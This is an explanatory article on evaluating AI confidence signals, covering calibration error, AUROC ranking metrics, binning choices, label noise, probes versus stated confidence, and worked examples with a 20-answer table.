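# Measuring whether an AI system's confidence matches its results: calibration error, ranking metrics, and counts of false-high and false-low confidence

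## Confidence, checked answers, and two different questions about them

An AI system that answers questions, writes code or forecasts events can often indicate how likely each answer is to be right. A language model (a program that produces text one short piece, or token, at a time) may write "90% sure" at the end of a reply. An engineer may instead read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of the reply, or ask the same question ten times and count how often the same reply comes back. A confidence signal is any number, label or act that people take to show how likely an answer is to be right. Once people have checked the answers, they can compare the signal with the results. Researchers have several metrics for this comparison, and a signal can do well on one and badly on another because the metrics do not all measure the same property.

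Accuracy does not settle the matter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that two models can both be right 90% of the time and still differ a good deal in usefulness, if only one of them attaches low confidence to its errors. They also went through the public reports on nine recent model families, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability scores but no measurement of confidence against results. (They offer this as an illustration and not as a full survey.)

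### One row per answer

Every metric starts from a table with one row per answer. Each row holds a confidence value and the answer's verified outcome, normally "correct" or "wrong". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) defines a prediction this way, as an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an outcome of 0 or 1.

An invented set of 20 tasks will serve as the running example. It is small enough to check by hand.

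| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| All | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |

The average confidence is 0.69, against an accuracy of 0.60.

For short questions, each answer is clearly one row, but a long output can be split into rows in different ways. If a model multiplies two matrices and gets one of a hundred entries wrong, the table could record one wrong answer, or 99 correct answers and one wrong one. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) scored such outputs from more than 50 models, both entry by entry and line by line. Confidence often failed to distinguish correct entries from incorrect ones, even where it was still informative about whole lines. A result about confidence therefore applies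 to the unit that each row describes and may not hold for larger or smaller units.

### Confidence and outcome must refer to the same answer

Common procedures break this rule, even though it sounds obvious. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a procedure that follows the rule, in which the model writes its reasoning, then an answer, and then its numerical estimate of the probability that this particular answer is correct.

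Confidence stated before solving a problem can reflect how hard the question looks, but not what the model goes on to write. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence stated before and after solving, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing). For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, AUROC was 0.500 before solving and 0.791 after. Confidence stated beforehand is a forecast about the question, which can be useful for deciding which model should get the task, but it should not be labeled "confidence in this answer" in a table.

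A less visible mismatch arises when the confidence comes from several sampled replies. One popular method samples several replies to the same question, groups them by meaning, and treats a wide spread across the groups as a sign of uncertainty. Earlier work checked a different reply, produced separately by always taking the most probable next token. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, checked a reply from the most confident group instead. With the model Qwen-2.5-7B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, this raised the AUROC from 0.707 to 0.780 when group size alone determined the confidence. Matching the reply to the confidence usually raised the AUROC, but not always. For a variant that weighted each group by the probability of its replies, the matched pairing scored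 0.704 and the mismatched one 0.717. A mismatch can therefore make a signal look better or worse, and in either case the result describes a pairing that nobody intended to study.

A good score also doesn't prove that each confidence value was paired with the right outcome. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates an estimator that uses only the difficulty of each question and ignores the answer, yet scores well on both calibration and ranking. The pairing has to be verified from the procedure, by establishing what text the model had already produced when the confidence value was generated and whether a later revision replaced the answer before it was checked.

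### What counts as a check

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list the usual methods for checking answers. A question-answering test compares the reply with a reference answer (exact match), a coding test runs the program on inputs with known results (unit tests), and a mathematics test compares the final value with the correct one. A forecast is checked against the event itself, so it cannot be included in any metric until the question resolves.

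All of these checks can go wrong, most visibly exact match. If the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model writes "the FBI", string comparison marks a correct answer as wrong, which is why Sarfati and colleagues have a second language model judge whether a forecast agrees with what happened. Lamb and colleagues found that standard checks penalised a full date when the reference gave only the year. Even a task with one computable solution can be scored in more than one way. Amit and colleagues compare entries by position, so one omitted entry can turn every later entry into an error even though the values are right. They argue that a correct value in the wrong place is often as harmful as a wrong value, which is reasonable for matrices but would be harsh for a list of facts.

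In a small table, a single wrong label noticeably changes the results. In the running example, mislabeling one of the ten answers at 0.9 changes the share correct in that group from 70% to 60% or 80%. Mislabeling one of the four answers at 0.3 changes that group's share by 25 percentage points.

More data does not fix the problem, because random labelling errors shift the results systematically. Suppose exactly 90% of a large group of answers at confidence 0.9 are correct, and the checker mislabels one answer in ten at random. The share it marks as correct is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so a perfectly calibrated signal looks overconfident by eight points. In a group at confidence 0.3 of which 30% are correct, the share would be 0.34, and the signal would look slightly underconfident.

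Label errors also distort the measured ranking. Suppose that half the answers are correct and that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the true AUROC is 1. With the same one-in-ten error rate, draw one answer labelled "correct" and one labelled "wrong". Both labels are right with probability 0.81, and the order is then correct. Exactly one label is wrong with probability 0.18. The two answers are then either both correct or both wrong, and each is equally likely to have the higher confidence. Both labels are wrong with probability 0.01, and the order is then reversed. The measured AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for sets with about as many correct answers as wrong ones. With error rate *p*, the measured AUROC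 is the true one times (1 − 2*p*), plus *p*. A true value of 0.60 would fall only to 0.58, so random errors lower the AUROC of a good signal more than that of a mediocre one and make the two look more alike.

Unlike random errors, checking errors that are correlated with a confidence signal favour some signals over others. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show how this happens through answer length. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives short answers high confidence, because every further token lowers the product. A widely used check that scores word overlap with the reference also favours short answers. The signal then appears to predict correctness when both are partly tracking length. In tests of eight ways to estimate uncertainty and seven ways to check answers, length alone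 competed with serious methods under several word-overlap and text-similarity checks, but came last when language models judged the answers. The language-model judges also agreed best with human annotators on 450 outputs. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend such judges, but only after comparing them with human labels on the task at hand, and warn that a judge may share errors with a confidence signal from the same model.

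The choice of checker can therefore favour a particular method, whether or not anybody intends it. When Ielanskyi and colleagues deliberately picked the most favourable checker for each method, perplexity (a measure of how improbable the tokens of an answer were under the model) ranked among the top three methods in 44% of cases, compared with 12.5% when they averaged over several judges.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports an experiment in which two checkers gave very different accuracies on the same 790 questions. A word-overlap check found 25.9% of the answers correct, with a large share ambiguous, while a language-model judge found 54.6% correct. The AUROC of one uncertainty signal changed little, from 0.571 to 0.599, with widely overlapping intervals. The choice of checker would have affected any claim about the size of the confidence values much more, since a signal whose average matched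 the first accuracy would be almost 29 points below the second.

### Calibration and ranking

That contrast depends on the distinction between calibration and ranking. Calibration is whether the confidence values are right as probabilities, so that, for example, 70% of the answers at 0.7 are correct. Ranking is whether correct answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the values are. Many papers call this "discrimination", and *CALIBER* (2026) calls it "failure prediction". AUROC measures ranking, while expected calibration error measures calibration by averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence.

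The running example does poorly on both questions. Answers at 0.9 are correct 70% of the time, so the high values are too high. Answers at 0.3 are correct half the time, so the low values are too low. The confidence values also only partly rank the answers, since answers at 0.9 are correct more often than the rest, but answers at 0.6 and 0.3 are correct equally often.

With the same 20 outcomes, confidence values can be perfectly calibrated without ranking the answers, or rank them perfectly while being poorly calibrated. If every confidence is 0.6, calibration is perfect because 12 of the 20 answers are correct, but there is no ranking because correct and wrong answers have the same confidence. If the 12 correct answers instead have confidence 0.99 and the eight wrong ones 0.9, the values Lamb and colleagues use in a two-answer version of this case, every correct answer ranks above every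 wrong one, but the answers at 0.9 are never right. The lack of ranking is the more serious failure. Someone who has checked enough cases could fix the calibration by replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.9 with 0, but no such replacement can rank answers that all have the same confidence.

Measurements on real models show the same divergence. Amit and colleagues found that reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) with an added instruction to think step by step had the largest improvement in calibration error of any set-up they tried, about 21% compared with ordinary models and prompts, but also the largest loss in AUROC, about 11.6%. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three signals with calibration errors between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. By the paper's measure,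 however, the share of correct answers varied more than twice as much across confidence levels for the signal based on agreement among repeated answers as for confidence stated in words. Part of this difference may come from the questions, since the three pooled figures did not cover the same set. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports data sets on which an AI's confidence was much the same whether its answer was right or wrong.

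Neither property guarantees that an individual answer is correct. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a system named Jev made six errors among 819 Portuguese answers at confidence 0.97 or more. That is an excellent record, but the confidence values alone can't be used to rule out in advance that a particular high-confidence answer is one of the six.

Which property matters depends on how someone uses the number. A person who reads "90%" will normally take it as a frequency and expect about one failure in ten, but in the running example they get three. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that people adjust their trust to how confident a model appears, acting on wrong answers that sound confident and double-checking right ones that sound hesitant. They conclude that ranking is the less useful property in deployment. This seems right for people who read the percentages, but it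 does not hold for every use.

A system that sends the least certain tenth of its answers to a human reviewer needs only the order of its confidence values. With 20 answers, it sends two of the four at 0.3. On average, one of those two will be wrong, hardly more than the 0.8 wrong answers expected from two random picks. Halving every confidence value, to 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15, changes the calibration, but the reviewer still receives two answers from the same four. The values themselves matter if the rule is instead to review every answer below 0.5. Under that rule, the reviewer receives four answers with the original values and all 20 with the halved ones.

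## The kinds of confidence signal and what each one claims

An evaluator has to know what the confidence values are supposed to mean before choosing a metric. Confidence signals fall into four kinds: claimed probabilities, scores that rank answers without a probability scale, ordered labels, and yes/no acts.

### Claimed probabilities

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask for one. Sarfati and colleagues asked the model how likely its answer was to be correct, as a number between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. Other prompts define the scale less precisely. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 stands for no confidence and 100 for absolute certainty. Most people would read 50 on that scale as "right half the time", and Dai and Wang do so when they compute calibration error, though the scale's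 definition doesn't strictly require it.

P(True) gives a similar probability without having the model write a number. An engineer shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads off the probability the model gives to the token "True". In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, a survey of uncertainty methods, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) object that this mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty in the model's judgement of it. That may make the value inaccurate, but it is still meant to be the probability that the answer is correct. A related signal, P(IK) (for "I know"), comes from a classifier that uses only the model's internal state after it reads the question. Like confidence stated before solving, P(IK) is a forecast of whether the model will answer the question correctly.

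A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Sarfati and colleagues' probes compute a single number *z* and convert it to *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). During training, the penalty is −log *p* for a correct answer and −log(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. Suppose 70% of the answers with a certain pattern of activations are correct. Their average penalty is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.7. Training therefore pushes *p* towards the observed frequency of correct answers, which is the reason to read *p* as a probability. This argument applies only to answers like those in the training set.

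### Stated confidence against a probe

Sarfati and colleagues compared the two signals on forecasting questions, such as which stadium would host a football match. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting. It received news excerpts with most questions, reasoned at length, and gave a short answer and a probability. The researchers trained probes on one attempt at each of about 52,000 questions, trying all 36 layers of the model, three ways of combining activations across the text, and seven stopping points in the reasoning. The test set had 302 other questions, with ten attempts at each. They repeated the comparison on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, with smaller training sets.

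| Model | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

The probe halved the forecaster's calibration error but ranked the answers no better. Stated confidence was nearly right below 0.5 and too high above it. Answers given a confidence of about 0.93 were correct 70% of the time, and those given about 0.75 were correct 44% of the time.

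The comparison gives the probe an advantage, though. The researchers seem to have picked the forecaster's probe from a grid of results on the same 302 test questions (for the GLM models, they used separate validation questions). More importantly, the probe was trained on tens of thousands of checked answers, while the stated confidence was used unadjusted. Recalibration fits a function on checked cases to turn a raw score into a probability. Since the two signals ranked equally well, recalibrating the stated confidence might have closed much of the gap.

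An experiment on competition mathematics compared recalibrated stated confidence with a probe, using a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in calibration. The recalibrated stated confidence had a lower calibration error, at 0.125 against 0.143 for the probe. The probe ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is more a failure of self-report than of self-knowledge. The forecaster's results give little support for this, because the probe separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than its stated confidence did. The results for GLM-4.5-Air give stronger support. After the researchers removed attempts in which the reasoning had already revealed a probability, the probe's AUROC was still 0.110 higher than that of the stated confidence (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash,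 a similar check left an advantage of 0.055, with an interval that included zero.

### Scores with an order but no probability scale

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T for an answer of *T* tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that this signal exists by construction, whereas other signals need a prompt or an interpretation.

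The product is the probability that the model would produce exactly this text, not the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose a model asked to name an agency writes "FBI" with probability 0.5 and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" with probability 0.4, and both are correct. At least 90% of its replies to this question are right, but neither wording has a probability above 0.5. The product can also overstate the chance of being correct, since a model that has learned a common misconception may give the false answer a probability of 0.95.

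The product also favours short answers. With every token at 0.9, an answer of four tokens scores 0.66 and one of 20 tokens scores 0.12. Length normalisation takes the *T*-th root of the product, which gives 0.9 in both cases. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities (the reciprocal of perplexity), not the probability that any answer is correct. Normalising can also reverse the order of two answers. Two tokens at 0.8 give a product of 0.64 and ten tokens at 0.9 give 0.35, but after normalisation the long answer scores higher, at 0.9 against 0.8. The raw and normalised versions are therefore different signals. Anyone reporting a result for "token probability" has to specify which one they used, which tokens count as the answer, and the wording of the prompt, which can also shift the probabilities.

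Agreement among repeated samples is the share of *K* replies that match the most common answer. With five samples, it can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. With two, it can only be 0.5 or 1, so a question on which the model gives the same answer 70% of the time will often score 1. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for three reasoning models on mathematics, the average AUROC of agreement was 0.706 with two samples, 0.761 with five and 0.794 with eight. Stated confidence, averaged over the replies that gave the majority answer, scored 0.734, 0.797 and 0.814 at the same sample counts. An equal mix of the two signals reached 0.842 with two samples. The mix is a good ranking signal, but it can't be read as a probability because it averages a stated probability with an agreement share.

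Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens and may have no effect on accuracy. When Sarfati and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, the 8B forecaster's average agreement fell from 66% to 30%. Its accuracy stayed within about a point of 37% up to a temperature of 1.6, then dropped to 33%. If agreement were treated as a probability of being correct, the same model with the same accuracy would be badly overconfident at one temperature and much less so at another.

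Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over alternatives: *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. Token entropy applies this formula to the possible next tokens and is usually averaged over the answer. Semantic entropy, as Ou and colleagues describe it, applies the formula to sampled replies that a second model has grouped by meaning. If five equally weighted replies form one group of four and one group of one, the entropy is 0.50 (with natural logarithms). If all five differ in meaning, it is 1.61.

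Such a score can rank answers well. Sarfati and colleagues computed the entropy over a larger forecaster's eight most probable answers before it reasoned, which ranged from 0 to 2.1. After reasoning, the model was right on about 56% of the questions in the lowest third of entropy, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the highest. But entropy is not a probability, and dividing it by its maximum rescales it to between 0 and 1 without relating it to how often answers are correct.

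### Ordered labels and the meaning of "very likely"

Some systems attach "low", "medium" or "high" to an answer, and most models can express doubt in ordinary phrases. These labels and phrases have an order, but the distances between them are unknown until somebody defines them. The definitions can be based on how people use the words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, did this for 115 phrases, using earlier psychological studies with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then fitted a second set of values to GPT-4o's answers on SciQ, a set of science questions, choosing the values that made the phrases in a reply best predict whether it was correct.

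| Phrase | People | Fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The fitted numbers reflect how replies containing each phrase turned out, which need not match any meaning the phrase has in GPT-4o's output. Taken literally, the value for "likely" implies that answers containing it were never right, which is hard to believe. The values also run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, as they would if they had been rescaled to fill that range. Their order is probably more informative than their sizes. People rate "very likely" slightly above "sure", but its fitted value is far below. These results come from one older model on one data set, so they do not establish how much confidence "very likely" warrants in a current system's output.

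A broader test in the same work suggests that people's values often, but not always, carry over to models. Duan and colleagues used these values to score answers from two models on several data sets. Correct answers tended to score higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and data set. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing. Using fitted values instead raised it to about 0.6.

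### Acts

A system also reveals something about its confidence when it answers, abstains, refuses or asks for help. Each of these signals is binary, and its meaning depends on the incentives. Suppose a correct answer scores one point, an abstention scores zero and a wrong answer loses *c* points. With probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is positive when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 0.75 if *c* is 3 and zero if *c* is 0. Most benchmarks set *c* to 0, according to work that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite, so a model tuned on them has little incentive to abstain, and its decision to answer is almost no evidence of its confidence.

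An abstention also leaves its row in the table of checked answers without a verified outcome, because there is no answer to check unless somebody makes the model answer anyway.

### Choosing a metric by rescaling

The four kinds differ in how far someone can change the values without changing what they mean.

| Kind of signal | Changes that leave the meaning intact |
|---|---|
| Claimed probability | Notation only, such as 90% for 0.9 |
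| Score with an order only | Any function that keeps the order |
| Ordered labels | Any other names or numbers in the same order |
| Yes/no act | Other names for the two acts |

A metric fits a confidence signal only if its result stays the same under every rescaling that preserves the signal's meaning.

In the 20-task example, answers at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 were correct 70%, 50% and 50% of the time, so the average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.17. If the values are stated percentages, that gap is a real fault in the signal. If they are agreement shares from ten samples, replacing them with 0.7, 0.51 and 0.49 keeps their order and loses none of the signal's meaning, yet the average gap falls to 0.005 while AUROC stays the same. Calibration error therefore does not suit agreement shares, because it depends on which of many equally good scales is used.

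Published results show the same problem. Duan and colleagues took uncertainty scores for GPT-4o and rescaled each method's scores to run from 0 to 1. Semantic entropy then had an average calibration error of 0.67 over three data sets, compared with 0.13 for predictive entropy, an older method that uses the probabilities of the sampled texts. They also tried isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never changes direction and so preserves the order of the scores, apart from ties. This gave errors of 0.050 for semantic entropy and 0.057 for predictive entropy. Which method had the lower error depended on the rescaling, so neither comparison shows which raw score is better calibrated.

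Ou and colleagues list semantic entropy as a method to judge by ranking metrics, and note that an uncertainty score need not be a calibrated probability. They still report its calibration error, which is 0.66 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B on trivia questions. Their overall table of methods averages seven metrics, three of which depend on the scale of the scores, so a method's place in it depends partly on how its scores were converted.

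Del and colleagues avoid calibration metrics because agreement is coarse and depends on *K*, and because stated confidence is often mis-scaled. The first reason is sound. The second is reasonable for their purpose, which was to find out how much information each signal holds, but it doesn't justify exempting stated percentages in general. If a model writes "90%" for answers that are right 70% of the time, its claim is false, and calibration error is designed to detect this. The principle also allows ranking metrics for claimed probabilities, since these metrics stay the same when scores are rescaled without changing their order, including when "90%" is rewritten as "0.9".

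### Three hard cases

A percentage that only takes the values 90 and 95 looks more like a label with two levels. Real models come fairly close to this. In Dai and Wang's tests, each model used its three most common numbers for between 78% and 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. GPT-5.2 most often wrote 95, and was right on 85% of those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of the questions, and was right on 79% of them. Dai and Wang think a model's most common number works as a default output.

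When a model reports only 90% or 95% confidence, those numbers are still claimed probabilities, because "95%" means the same to a reader whether or not the model ever writes "40%". Calibration error can be measured, but it only checks whether 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence are correct, and 95% of those given at 95%. A ranking metric can show only whether the answers at 95% are correct more often than those at 90%.

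Stated confidence also depends on the scale in the prompt. A model that would say 90 on the usual scale from 0 to 100 should say 96 on a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 means no confidence. Dai and Wang found that models adapted poorly to unusual ranges and kept choosing round numbers. For every model they tested, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than the usual scale. A calibration result for stated confidence is therefore specific to the scale used in the prompt.

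When a probe is used on tasks it wasn't trained on, its output still looks like a probability, but its training no longer guarantees that it matches the frequency of correct answers. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained probes and other estimators on ten data sets and tested them on six different ones, covering subjects including medicine, law, finance and mathematics. The best AUROC was 0.672 and the best calibration error was 0.148, and no method was best at both. The forecasting probe of Sarfati and colleagues did better on unfamiliar news sources. Its calibration error was 0.064 on sports news and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, compared with 0.044 on the original test.

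Which metric fits depends on how people use the output. If they will read 0.8 as "80% likely to be right", the output is a claimed probability, and calibration error measures how far such claims are from the actual accuracy. If they use it only to decide which answers to review first, only the order of the scores matters, and a ranking metric fits. They have to decide which use applies before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone with a badly calibrated probe could claim afterwards that its numbers were never meant as probabilities.

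Suppose a system marks answers "high" without anyone having defined the word. If 80% of those answers are correct, the label can't be called overconfident or underconfident, because there is no stated figure to compare with 80%. An evaluator can still report the 80% and check whether answers marked "high" are right more often than answers marked "low". If the documentation defines "high" as at least 90%, the same result shows that the label is overconfident. If the evaluator instead takes a figure from a table of human ratings of the word, the comparison tests whether a reader who takes "high" in its ordinary sense will trust the answers too much.

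## Calibration error: what it measures and when it is valid

A claimed probability can be wrong by a definite amount. If the answers that a system gives at 0.9 are right 70% of the time in the long run, the claim is off by 0.2. The true calibration error is the average of these gaps over all the answers the system would give. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, define it as

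TCE = (E[ |*c* − P(correct | *c*)|^*k* ])^(1/*k*)

where *c* is the confidence, P(correct | *c*) is the long-run share of correct answers at that confidence, and E is the average over answers. With *k* = 1, this is the plain average gap.

A system's calibration error depends on the mix of questions it is tested on, because the error reflects how often the system reports each confidence value as well as the share of answers that are correct at that value. Suppose the share correct at confidence *c* is always *c*², so answers at 0.9 are right 81% of the time and answers at 0.5 are right 25% of the time. The calibration error is then 0.09 on questions where the system always reports 0.9, and 0.25 on questions where it always reports 0.5.

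### Estimating the error from checked answers

Nobody can observe long-run shares directly, so evaluators sort the checked answers into bins of similar confidence. In each bin they take the distance between the average confidence and the share correct, and weight it by the bin's share of all answers. The sum is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |conf_b − acc_b|

where bin *b* holds *n*_b of the *N* answers. Roelofs and colleagues prefer to read the first letter as "estimated", since the figure comes from a sample, and in small samples it can be well above zero even for a perfectly calibrated system.

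The running example needs no decision about bins, because its confidence takes only three values.

| Confidence | Share of answers | Share correct | Signed gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.04 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.17. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.2. The root-mean-square version, with *k* = 2, averages the squared gaps and takes the square root, which gives √(0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.04) = 0.176.

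These figures are close together because the gaps are similar in size. Suppose instead that a tenth of a system's answers are off by 0.5 and the rest are perfectly calibrated. Its ECE is 0.05, its root-mean-square error is 0.16 and its maximum error is 0.5. A system that is off by 0.05 everywhere scores 0.05 on all three. Roelofs and colleagues use the root-mean-square version because very badly calibrated predictions tend to do more harm. The maximum error is even more sensitive to such predictions, but it can come from a single bin with only a handful of answers.

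Unlike these figures, the signed gap shows whether confidence is too high or too low overall. It is the mean confidence minus the accuracy, which in the example is 0.69 − 0.60 = +0.09, so the system is overconfident on average. Adding the contributions with their signs gives the same result: 0.10 + 0.03 − 0.04 = +0.09. The signed gap can be zero even when there are large errors in both directions, because they cancel. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large models on tasks in a computer terminal, reports the signed gap as "overconfidence".

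### Errors that cancel

Most signals take many values, so each bin mixes several of them, and opposite errors in a bin can cancel. If the running example is split into two bins of ten answers, the answers with confidence 0.6 and 0.3 share a bin. That bin has an average confidence of 0.48 and half its answers are correct, so its gap is only 0.02. ECE falls from 0.17 to 0.11, even though the signal is unchanged. With all 20 answers in one bin, ECE falls to 0.09, the size of the signed gap. Merging bins either lowers ECE or leaves it unchanged.

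Very narrow bins cause a different problem. With one answer per bin, the share correct in each bin is either 0 or 1, so ECE becomes the average distance between confidence and outcome. A perfectly calibrated signal that always reports 0.7 would then have an ECE of 0.42. According to Roelofs and colleagues, the most popular choice is 15 bins of equal width, while some evaluators put equal numbers of answers in each bin. An ECE is hard to interpret if the binning rule isn't reported with it.

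One remedy is to use the bin only to estimate the share of correct answers, and to compare that share with each answer's own confidence. In the merged bin, the six answers at 0.6 are 0.1 away from the share of 0.5, and the four at 0.3 are 0.2 away, so the total returns to 0.17. Roelofs and colleagues prove that this version is never smaller than ordinary ECE. It matches the original figure exactly here only because answers at 0.6 and 0.3 are right equally often.

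Because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin, ECE can improve when a system's confidence gets worse. *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Sakai, 2024) constructs an example with nine answers in three bins of three. In the lowest bin, every answer has confidence 0.4 and two are correct, so the bin is underconfident. Raising the confidence of its one wrong answer from 0.4 to 0.6 brings the bin's average confidence closer to its accuracy, and ECE improves from 0.178 to 0.156. Sakai concludes that averaging within bins is unsuitable for anyone who wants to penalise overconfidence and underconfidence separately. However, much of the problem in this example comes from how the answers are binned. If answers share a bin only when their confidence is identical, the same change raises ECE to 0.244.

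Finer bins don't separate overconfidence from underconfidence when both occur at the same reported confidence. Suppose a system reports 0.8 for every legal and every medical question, and is right on 60% of the legal ones and all of the medical ones. If the two kinds are equally common, ECE is zero, and so is the true calibration error, because its definition groups answers by confidence alone. A lawyer using this system needs the figure for legal questions, which can't be recovered from the pooled one. *Zuse* (2026), a report on a model that makes classification decisions in European languages, describes a case in which a low pooled calibration error masked differences between groups. Those differences followed the task more than the language. On one set of items, the gap between confidence and accuracy varied across languages with a standard deviation of 0.015 for the largest model, about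 what sampling noise would produce.

### Four premises

Anyone with a column of numbers between 0 and 1 and a column of outcomes can compute ECE. To conclude that a system's probabilities are wrong by that amount, an evaluator needs four premises:

1. The signal claims a probability.
2. The event it refers to is the event that somebody checked.
3. That event either happened or did not.
4. The checked cases represent the population that the claim is about.

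A score's meaning matters, as the first premise requires, even though any score between 0 and 1 can be binned. Binning only makes the subtraction possible. If eight of ten sampled replies agree, an agreement share of 0.8 is true even when all eight are wrong, so a low share of correct answers at 0.8 does not make it false. The case against the premise is stronger when a product displays the share to users as "80%", because the people who chose that display have made a claim about correctness that can be false.

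The second premise requires only that the forecast and the check concern the same event, so a model can make the forecast before it has produced anything. *Blind Spots*, for example, gave each model a task description, asked for its probability of completing the task, and compared that forecast with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. Both concern the same event, that the model completes the task. However, the study asked for each forecast five times and averaged the replies, so its result describes an averaged forecast, and a user who asks once will get a noisier one.

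The third premise is harder to meet when outcomes are graded. Suppose a model is 90% sure that its summary is correct, and nine of the summary's ten claims are true. An evaluator who enters 0.9 as the outcome will find a perfect match, even though the model's confidence was about the whole summary, which contains an error. A graded outcome can be fairly compared only with a signal that predicts the grade, such as "I expect 90% of these claims to be true". Otherwise, the evaluator can set a pass mark in advance or check each claim separately, but the confidence must then refer to passing that mark or to the individual claim. Repeated attempts at one task don't cause this problem, because each attempt still succeeds or fails.

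No test set matches future use exactly, so the fourth premise is never strictly true. The effect of a mismatch depends on whether calibration differs between kinds of question. Suppose that at confidence 0.8 a system is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. On a test with three easy questions for every hard one, 80% of its answers are correct and it has no calibration error. If users ask three hard questions for every easy one, 60% of its answers at 0.8 are correct, so it is overconfident by 20 points. ActuIA's *GPT more confident on difficult tasks where it makes the most mistakes* describes a similar pattern in three older OpenAI models, whose confidence was least reliable on the hardest tasks in LifeEval, a test with several levels of difficulty. If evaluators know how the test differs from expected use, they can report each level of difficulty separately or reweight the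 test to match. They can discover unknown differences only by checking cases from actual use.

### Open-ended answers

Calibration error is harder to measure for free-form replies because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and providers often don't reveal token probabilities. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) address this in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* by sampling several replies and grouping them by meaning, as in semantic entropy. They treat the largest group as the system's answer and its share of the samples as the confidence. They then check the answer against the reference and apply the usual ECE formula.

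The share of the largest group is exaggerated when the same samples are used to choose the most common answer and to measure its share. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. In five samples, the more common answer must appear at least three times, and its share averages 0.69, although the model's true rate of giving it is 0.5. Wang and colleagues therefore also test a version that chooses the answer on one set of samples and measures its share on another, which gives 0.5 on average in this example.

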